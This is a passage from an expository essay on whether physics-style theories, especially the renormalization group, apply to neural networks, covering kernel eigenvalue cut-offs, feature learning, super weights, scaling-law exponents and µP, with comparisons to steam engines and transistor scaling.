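None of the four candidates has units, because the numbers in a network have none. A physicist who rescales after coarse-graining changes the unit of length, and the units of other quantities change accordingly. Greenspan and colleagues therefore say that rescaling in a network must rest on principles nobody yet knows.

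### How much a cut-off loses

For many data sets, the kernel's kth largest eigenvalue falls roughly as 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive number that depends on the data and the network. This spectrum has no gap to mark where it should be cut. Even with α = 1, the 101st eigenvalue is only 2 per cent smaller than the 100th.

A cut is harmless if the eigenvalues fall steeply enough. The table shows the share of the total variance lost by keeping only the first 100 modes, and the number of modes needed to keep 99 per cent of it.

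| Eigenvalues fall as | Share lost after 100 modes | Modes needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k² | 0.6% | About 60 |
| 1/k^1.2 | 36% | About 6 billion |
| 1/k^1.1 | 60% | About 6 × 10^19 |

These figures assume infinitely many modes. With only 10,000, the loss in the last row would be 35 per cent instead of 60, which is still far too much to ignore. A real data set can easily have more than 10,000 modes.

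A steep spectrum can therefore provide much of the scale separation that a gap would. A shallow one cannot, but it is still self-similar, because doubling k always divides the eigenvalue by the same factor. Self-similarity lets the RG work at a critical point, so theorists have reason to try the RG on a shallow spectrum.

### Absorbing what the cut-off removes

Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, apply the RG to infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, where the kernel stays fixed during training. Suppose there are η training examples, and the right answers contain random errors of variance σ². On average, the network then learns a fraction of about

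λ/(λ + σ²/η)

of a mode with eigenvalue λ. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples, it learns 99 per cent of a mode with eigenvalue 0.1, half of one with eigenvalue 0.001, and 1 per cent of one with eigenvalue 0.00001.

Howard and colleagues remove the modes that the network can't learn, one thin slice at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. These modes still make the outputs vary, and for the remaining modes this variation is equivalent to extra noise in the answers. Each slice therefore adds its total variance to the noise variance σ². The coarse-graining stops at the first mode the network can learn, so the amount of data determines how far it goes.

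The slowest-decaying spectrum in the table has eigenvalues of exactly 1/k^1.1. With σ² = 1, ignoring every mode after the 100th gives an estimate of about 160 examples to learn half of mode 100. Absorbing those modes instead raises σ² to about 7.3 and the estimate to about 1,160 examples. With eigenvalues of 1/k², the two estimates are 10,000 and 10,100, so absorbing the modes hardly matters.

This method requires each slice it removes to have a much smaller variance than σ², but it does not require a gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. A large data set makes the variance condition easy to meet, because a mode is unlearnable only if its eigenvalue is below about σ²/η.

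The simple rule for σ² also assumes that the modes are statistically independent across the data. If they are not, the extra noise is stronger for some inputs than for others. Howard and colleagues tested this correction with inputs x drawn from a normal distribution and a kernel with only two modes, x and x² − 1. The target was x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which has no overlap with either mode, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Averaged over many training sets of 100 points, the output instead had a small slope, as the correction predicts (below 0.03 by their formula). A calculation that ignored the fine mode would not have predicted this slope.

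### Renormalization without locality

Howard and colleagues remove modes but do not rescale the rest. In physics, rescaling separates relevant couplings from irrelevant ones. When the cut-off falls by a factor of ℓ, a coupling's strength changes by a factor of ℓ^γ, where γ is its scaling dimension. A coupling with positive γ grows and is relevant, while one with negative γ shrinks and is irrelevant.

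Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the rescaling step. They start from the lazy limit and introduce a weak term in the fourth power of the network's error, which can come from finite width or from a different loss. In a physical field theory, a similar term would be local, involving the field at only one point at a time. In the network, the term is approximately the square of the total squared error, so it multiplies the squared error on each input by the squared error on every other input, however different the inputs are.

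The modes also form a discrete list, while rescaling works most naturally on a continuous range. Because of these two features, different effects of the same term grow at different rates, so no single γ describes it. Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace γ with a "scaling interval", which for this term runs from γ − 1 to γ, where γ is the value that ordinary rescaling would give. In the case they treat in most detail, with α = 0.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so halving the number of modes strengthens the term's effects by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3. The whole interval is above zero, so the term is relevant. If an interval included zero, this test could not be used to tell whether the term was relevant.

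Without locality, the flow equations also depend on how much coarse-graining has already taken place, so they have no fixed point of the usual kind. There is still one form of universality. With more training examples, the network can learn more modes, so the coarse-graining stops sooner and the extra term has less chance to grow. Networks that differ in this term therefore become more alike as the data increase, and approach the Gaussian limit.

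Peraza Coppola and colleagues used their equations to adjust the settings of a model with 500 training examples to match one with 1,000. In simulations, the two models' errors agreed on the modes they shared, after allowing for the number of examples. The simulations used Langevin training and only a weak non-linearity. Within those limits, the result suggests that the RG can work without strict locality, but that theorists have to rework it for networks.

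### Neurons and their averages

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, look for a separation of scales between single neurons and averages over a whole layer. Averages over a wide layer barely vary between training runs, as in the Gaussian limit, even though a single neuron's value varies erratically. The layer's kernel consists of such averages, one for each pair of inputs, and Seroussi and colleagues argue that neighbouring layers affect each other only through these kernels.

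This is notable because the kernels here adapt to the data, whereas at infinite width they stay as they were before training. The size of the change depends on a number χ, which is proportional to the training error times the square of the number of examples, divided by the width. Because of the square, χ can be 1 or more even when the width is so large that random variation between neurons is negligible. The theory assumes that 1/width is small but does not assume that χ is small.

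A convolutional network trained on 1,600 examples shows why the distinction matters. Its width is the number of channels, C, where each channel is one filter applied at every position. An ordinary first-order correction to the infinite-width limit would multiply the variance of the filter weights in the direction useful for the task by 1/(1 − 633/C). With 640 channels, this factor is 94. With 320, it is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Yet 1/C is only 0.002 with 640 channels and 0.003 with 320. The equations of Seroussi and colleagues gave accurate predictions at both widths.

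They also trained a three-layer convolutional network to imitate a smaller one. The variance of its first-layer weights was 0.254 in the direction the smaller network used and about 0.039 in random directions, so the larger network had clearly learned the feature. The weights still followed a nearly perfect bell curve. In the hidden layer's kernel, a visible gap separated the largest eigenvalues from the rest, so training can create a gap of the ordinary kind too, at least on an artificial task.

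In a deeper network trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlations between layers and between channels were mostly around 0.001, as the theory requires, but the strongest pattern in each of the first two layers was not Gaussian. The theory also assumes Langevin training that has reached equilibrium, and it does not cover fully connected networks with the usual 1/√n scaling of the output. Those networks learn features noticeably only when a layer has a handful of neurons, which is too few for a stable average. The theory does cover them if the output is made smaller, as in the rich regime.

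### Evidence that most detail can go

There is also more general evidence that much of the detail in large models is unimportant. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen: compression of a system's states, as in the RG, and compression of its parameters, where only a few combinations of the parameters affect the behaviour.

A sum of two decaying exponentials, e^(−at) + e^(−bt), shows what compression of the parameters means. When a and b both equal 1, raising both by 0.1 lowers the sum at t = 1 by 9.5 per cent, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it by only 0.5 per cent. So a + b is called a "stiff" combination and a − b a "sloppy" one. Someone who fits this model to data will learn a + b accurately and a − b poorly, but will still make good predictions.

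Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, argue that physical theories work for the same reason. Consider a particle that hops up to three places left or right at each step, with a separate probability for each of the seven possible moves. After many steps, its position follows a bell curve that depends only on the mean and variance of a single hop, so other combinations of the seven probabilities no longer matter. Machta and colleagues found the same hierarchy of important and unimportant combinations in models from many areas of science, including areas where nobody has a systematic way to coarse-grain. Such a hierarchy can exist without locality, and it need not contain a gap between the important combinations and the unimportant ones.

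Trained networks show similar signs. In 2024 Jialin Mao and coauthors found that the predictions of networks with different architectures and training methods follow nearly the same low-dimensional path during training. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which people could delete 30 to 50 per cent of a language model's weights without retraining it. It also cites a case in which adjusting only 200 random combinations of weights achieved 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's performance.

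Their experiments suggest that the important directions are combinations of weights rather than single weights. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to answer school science questions, 61 per cent of which it answered correctly beforehand. Adjusting whole weight matrices along only a few patterns raised accuracy to 67 per cent, while adjusting only the largest individual weights lowered it to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing. Adjusting 4,096 weights at random positions in the same type of layer gave 64 per cent. So a theorist who orders a network's weights by size is probably using the wrong variables.

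### Evidence that detail matters

A few individual weights nevertheless have an enormous effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly 7 billion weights in the language model Llama-7B to zero. They then measured the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each point in a text.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tests |
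|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| The 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |

The super weight is in an early layer, where it helps produce one extremely large value. Skip connections carry that value unchanged through the rest of the network. Among other effects, the super weight makes common words such as "the" less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the large value without restoring the weight recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Yu and colleagues found no more than six such weights in any model they examined.

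Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they deleted the largest weights instead and found no measurable effect. Those models may have super weights elsewhere, so this result shows only that a weight's size is not a reliable way to identify super weights. Models also differ in how much they rely on a single large signal. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel from LLaDA-8B makes it repeat itself endlessly, while removing the strongest channel from Llama-3.1-8B only slightly lowers its accuracy.

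Super weights are hard to reconcile with theories that rely on averaging. Howard and colleagues, for example, expect universal behaviour in networks partly because each parameter matters so little. But super weights do not rule out separate scales, because physical theories also have a few parameters that matter a great deal. An ordering that put super weights among the coarse variables would be consistent with the evidence. It may not be hard to construct, since Yu and colleagues could find super weights by looking for unusually large values in a single pass through the network.

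Deleting a weight is also a much larger change than the small variations that theories of sloppiness describe. A model does not work without its super weight, but when Yu and colleagues increased that weight moderately, accuracy changed very little and even improved slightly.

A direction's importance can also change during training. Staats and colleagues found that in the language model Pythia, the weight-matrix directions with the largest singular values aligned with the main patterns in the matrices' inputs within the first 1,000 updates, but those with the smallest aligned only late in training. A cut-off that was safe early on could therefore later remove something the model had learned.

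Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, raise a different problem. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Suppose a theory discards 10,000 directions, and a small change in any one of them moves the output by 0.001. Random changes in all of them mostly cancel and move the output by about 0.1, but if someone chooses the signs so that every change pushes the output the same way, it moves by 10. A cut-off that is harmless on average can therefore cause a large error on an adversarial input. Physicists seldom have to consider this case, because the small changes in a system such as a magnet are not chosen to maximize their combined effect.

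### What to measure

Most of this evidence is indirect, because it comes from deleting weights or comparing eigenvalues. Greenspan and colleagues want a chosen behaviour to change by no more than a fixed amount when only the discarded directions are changed. Researchers can test this more directly with an experiment on a trained network.

1. Choose an ordering, a cut-off, a behaviour to measure and a tolerable error before looking at the results.
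2. Leave the coarse variables alone and replace the fine ones with random values of typical size. Record how much the behaviour changes.
3. Search for the change to the fine variables, within the same size limit, that alters the behaviour most.
4. Repeat both tests at many cut-offs, and on inputs unlike those used to choose the ordering.
5. Disturb one variable at a time and measure how quickly the effect fades with distance along the ordering.

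If the network has a gap, the error in the fourth step should drop sharply at a certain cut-off and then stay low. If the error instead falls steadily as a power of the cut-off, the network has no gap but may be self-similar, and the RG is worth trying. If the error varies erratically, the ordering is probably wrong. Only the fifth step tests locality.

Random changes and worst-case changes could easily give different answers. A theory of average performance would suit a network that passed only the random test, but it couldn't rule out rare, dangerous behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, a term from physics for quantities that shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour. Ordinary tests can miss these features if the researcher measures the wrong behaviour.

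A search can find a harmful change but cannot prove that none exists, so a guarantee would also need a mathematical bound. Greenspan and colleagues expect such bounds first in toy models and under restricted conditions. For a large language model, this experiment could show at most that a determined attempt to break a particular cut-off had failed.

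## Can there be laws of a thing people keep redesigning?

Engineers change architectures, optimizers and training data every year, so an ordering of variables that works in one network may fail in the next. Even a careful measurement of a language model from 2020 may be of little use for understanding one built today, whereas old measurements of the electron are still useful.

Scaling laws, the best-known regularities of language models, are a good test of this objection because researchers have measured them across several generations of models.

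### The power law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web. The loss was minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. When neither data nor training time held the model back, the loss followed

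L = (N₀/N)^0.076,

where N is the number of weights and N₀ is about 8.8 × 10^13. At 1.5 billion weights this gives a loss of 2.30. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, so halving it takes roughly 9,000 times as many weights. Similar laws held for the number of training tokens D, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.050.

At a fixed N, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which holds for gases made of very different molecules.

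They also knew that the laws had to fail eventually, because text is never fully predictable and so the loss cannot fall to zero. Two of the laws also contradict each other for very large models, since at around 10^12 weights the law for computation predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows.

### An exponent that depended on the method

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as computation to the power 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and estimated this exponent in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With 1,000 times as much computation, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model 155 times as large, trained on 6 times as much text.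 With an exponent of 0.5, model size and text both grow 32 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation.

One of their three estimates came from fitting the formula

L = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b,

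where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. Minimizing L with ND fixed makes the best N grow as computation to the power b/(a + b). Their fit had a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives 0.46. When *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the same runs, the exponents became 0.35 and 0.37, which give 0.51.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team erred by not matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's method on two web-text datasets and correcting one thing at a time.

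| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row corresponds to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before they adjusted for batch size, which brought it down to 0.73. Their warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens. That was longer than the best total training length for some small models, so those models had to train for too long. This made the best model size seem to grow faster than it does.

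Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted weights. Kaplan's count left out the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Embeddings make up half of a model that has 10 million other weights, but less than 5 per cent of one with a billion. Pearce and Song simulated small models that obeyed Hoffmann's formula exactly, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 when they left the embeddings out of the count.

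The two explanations give the causes different weights, but in both, the learning-rate decay was not the main cause. More importantly for the objection, Porian and colleagues moved the exponent from about 0.85 to 0.5 without changing the architecture or the data.

The exponent for the loss itself can also depend on the analysis. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss and got 0.057 for computation at a fixed batch size, while Hoffmann's formula gives 0.178 for the loss above the floor L₀. If L₀ is 1.7 and the loss is 2.5, the loss can fall by only another 0.8, so an exponent of 0.178 for the part above the floor looks like 0.178 × 0.8/2.5 = 0.057 for the whole. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a similar drop in the exponent, to about 0.05, after refitting another team's results without a floor.

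Hoffmann's formula needs correcting too. It adds separate terms for N and D, so it implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that this is false, and raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. For the largest models in its own runs, this reduced the average error in the predicted loss from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. On another team's runs, the error fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. But at the scale of the leading models, the best number of tokens per weight differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas.

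Developers often keep the ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N) fixed as they scale up. N and D then rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that laws fitted to such runs can predict poorly at other ratios.

### What determines the exponents?

Many theorists think the exponents come from the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of a text collection. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, say as 1/n^q. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as the model sees more context, say as 1/n^p for n tokens of context.

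Suppose the correlation between tokens falls with the distance n between them as n^(−q), and the model's loss above its floor falls with the length n of context it can use as n^(−p). With D tokens of training text, chance fluctuations hide any correlation weaker than about 1/√D. The model can therefore use only about D^(1/(2q)) tokens of context, and its loss above the floor falls as D^(−p/(2q)). This formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched measurements on GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

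Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents are the same across a wide range of data and architectures, and that only the coefficients differ. They attribute this to the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. The correct next token is often nearly certain, and a softmax approaches certainty only as the scores grow very large. As they grow, the gradient weakens, and the loss above its floor falls as training time to the power −1/3. If every example is new, the same exponent applies to the amount of data.

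They point out that two fits to Hoffmann's runs gave exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, both close to 1/3. This is weak support, because the two exponents differ from each other by more than either differs from 1/3. A better test would train one architecture on several text collections for which Cagnetta's formula predicts clearly different exponents.

The scaling exponent may also depend on the optimizer. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied regression on fixed random features. The exponent for model size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with the natural gradient, which rescales each step using the curvature. Doubling the model's size therefore lowers the loss by 8 per cent with gradient descent and 19 per cent with the natural gradient.

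Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, found a scaling exponent that stays the same when the optimizer changes. They trained a single softmax layer to imitate another and split its loss into a part due to scores that are still too small and a part due to weights that point in the wrong direction. During a run with SGD, both parts fell with an exponent of about 1/3. With Adam, the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08. But when they chose the best learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, the exponent for the total loss was 0.34 with both optimizers, and five other optimizers gave consistent results.

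These two findings are compatible because one is about model size in regression and the other is about data in classification. Both come from models much simpler than a transformer. For real networks, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that the fitted exponents depend more on the data than on architectural details, a pattern that current theory only partly explains.

### Beating the power law by choosing the data

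If the exponents depend on the data, developers can change them by choosing which examples to use. Suppose a model must learn the point between 0 and 1 that separates two classes. With D random labelled examples, the nearest ones on either side of the boundary are about 2/D apart, so the error falls as 1/D. A model trained on those two examples alone would do as well as one trained on all D.

In 2022 Ben Sorscher and coauthors used statistical physics to calculate this effect for a simple network. They found that the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, if someone can rank the examples by difficulty and keeps the hardest. When there are few examples to begin with, keeping the easiest works better. In experiments on image classifiers, the error also fell faster than a power law. On ImageNet, however, most existing ranking methods worked poorly, and the best one needed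 a lot of computation and a label for every image.

The usual power law describes training on examples taken as they come, and developers can do better by selecting examples. They still need data to select from. In the example with the line, someone has to collect D points to find the two good ones.

### Laws, or summaries of a recipe?

Porian and colleagues distinguish between the ideal L(N, D) and the one researchers measure in practice. The ideal is the lowest loss that any architecture and training method could reach with N weights and D tokens. In practice, researchers measure the loss for one configuration that earlier teams have tuned. Their result is closer to a summary of that training recipe, and it holds only while the design stays the same, as do the consequences of a chosen symmetry.

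Loss still falls smoothly and predictably with scale after many changes of architecture, which was not assured in 2020. The exponents and the best ratio of data to weights have been much less stable. *ArchSpace* (2026), which compares recent model families, fits a separate law for the best learning rate for each family, because the exponents in earlier studies varied with the optimizer, the schedule and how the network was set up.

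A law for the best possible recipe would better deserve to be called a law. The result of Lee and colleagues is a small example because it describes the best loss over all learning rates and batch sizes. But no one can search over all architectures, so a law of this kind for language models would have to come from theory.

### Designing networks to fit the theory

Redesign can also help theorists, because engineers can set up a network so that a theory applies to it. They can set every weight before training starts, whereas a physicist can bring a magnet to its critical temperature but cannot change the forces between its atoms.

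Take a wide network in which σ is the S-shaped function tanh, the biases have variance 0.05, and the weights have variance w/n, where n is the width. If two inputs are nearly identical, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by about

χ = w × the average of σ′(h)²,

where σ′ is the slope of σ and h is a neuron's input. With w = 1.5, χ is about 0.94, and after 100 layers only 0.2 per cent of the squared distance is left. The network can no longer tell the inputs apart, and theorists call it ordered. With w = 2, χ is about 1.05, small differences grow from layer to layer, and the network is chaotic. The boundary is at w ≈ 1.76, where χ = 1. The same factor multiplies the squared gradient as it passes back through each layer, so gradients vanish on one side of the boundary and explode on the other.

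In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and coauthors found that this calculation predicts which networks can be trained. The distance shrinks by a factor of e over −1/ln χ layers, a length that is about 16 layers for w = 1.5 and infinite at the boundary. In their experiments, networks could learn at depths up to about six times this length.

A year later, Lechao Xiao and coauthors trained a convolutional network with 10,000 layers and no skip connections or normalization. They set its initial weights at the boundary and also chose them to preserve the signal's length in every direction, because χ controls only the average. The theory predicts only whether a network can train, and the extra depth did not make this one more accurate on new images.

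### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The maximal update parameterization, or µP, is a more useful example of the same approach. It specifies how initial weights and learning rates should change with width, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one.

µP's main rule is to make the learning rate η proportional to 1/n in the hidden layers, where n is the number of values each neuron receives. Adam moves each weight by about η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. If the n values are of order 1 and the weight changes all push the neuron's total input the same way, that total changes by about nη. With η fixed, the total would change 16 times as much per step in a network 16 times as wide. Under µP, a learning rate of 0.004 at width 256 therefore becomes 0.00025 at width 4,096. µP also shrinks the initial output, as in the rich regime.

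In 2022 Greg Yang and coauthors tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model. They also beat the published results of BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, using settings from a model with 13 million.

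Lucas Lingle reported in 2024 that using µP to carry settings across widths worked in most important cases for models with up to 10 billion weights but failed in a few. In the same year, Katie Everett and coauthors trained tens of thousands of models and found that other parameterizations can also carry settings across widths if each type of layer gets its own learning-rate rule. One of these parameterizations did better than µP. These results support the principle of working out how each layer's updates grow with width more than they support µP's particular rules.

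Simon and colleagues add that the theory describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the settings carry over so well at ordinary widths. Extending the theory to depth has produced two limits. Each layer's contribution scales as 1/depth in one and 1/√depth in the other, and researchers do not yet know which limit matters more.

µP does not by itself adjust the learning rate for longer training, either. In the toy model of Lee and colleagues, the best learning rate for Adam falls as D^(−0.25), and they cite an exponent of 0.32 for language models. By the second figure, a run with 100 times as much data needs a learning rate about a quarter as large.

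### Steam engines and transistors

Other artifacts have excellent physical theories even though engineers keep redesigning them. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern terms, an engine with a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/450, or a third, of its heat into work. This limit applies to any design, including steam turbines that nobody had built in Carnot's time. Simon and colleagues also mention aircraft, whose builders worked largely by trial and error before aerodynamics was well understood.

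Transistor scaling is a closer parallel to µP. In 1974 Robert Dennard and coauthors showed that if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, the power per unit of area stays constant. Chipmakers used this rule for about three decades. It failed in the mid-2000s, when they could not lower the voltage further without letting too much current leak through transistors that were switched off.

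People redesign steam engines and transistors too, but both obey physical laws that nobody chose. Carnot's limit on an engine's efficiency comes from the second law of thermodynamics, and a transistor's leakage depends on how heat spreads the energies of electrons, which no designer can change. A network's weights, however, follow whatever update rule the programmer writes.

This reply is correct, but it leaves out mathematics, which nobody chose either. The central limit theorem and the counting argument behind µP will apply to any future architecture that adds up many similar terms. But mathematics does not supply the equivalent of silicon's measured properties, the numbers needed to get predictions about a particular device from a general theory. In a network, many of those numbers have to come from the data.

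### Data that nobody designed

People write text and take photographs for their own purposes, without following a specification or a known physical law. Theorists still have to account for this data, because no learning method generalizes well on completely arbitrary data. A network that generalizes well must rely on some regularity in the data.

One common assumption is that the inputs are Gaussian and the right answer depends on only a few directions in them. This makes exact calculations possible, but photographs and sentences are not Gaussian.

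In the other, the data have power-law statistics, as word frequencies do in many languages. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* combines the kernel spectrum 1/k^(1+α) with a similar assumption about the right answer, that its share in the kth mode falls as 1/k^(1+β). With P examples, a wide network in the lazy regime learns roughly the first P^(1/(1+α)) modes. The share it misses is the sum of the remaining terms, so the loss falls roughly as

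P^(−β/(1+α)).

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the exponent is 0.25. The derivation is sound, but it yields a power law because it assumes two other power laws, and both α and β have to be measured. Liu and Gore's proposal is interesting partly because it doesn't need such assumptions.

There is also some evidence that data matter more than design. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with very different architectures that were trained on the same pictures and then turned the same random noise into nearly identical images. Differences between the architectures can't explain this similarity, though features they share might. If this is typical, a theory of the data would still apply after many redesigns of the network.

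But data change too. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites evidence that the best number of tokens per weight is lower for higher-quality text, so better filtering can make an old rule outdated even if the architecture stays the same. Cagnetta and colleagues partly address this, because researchers can measure their two statistics on any new collection of text before training a model on it.
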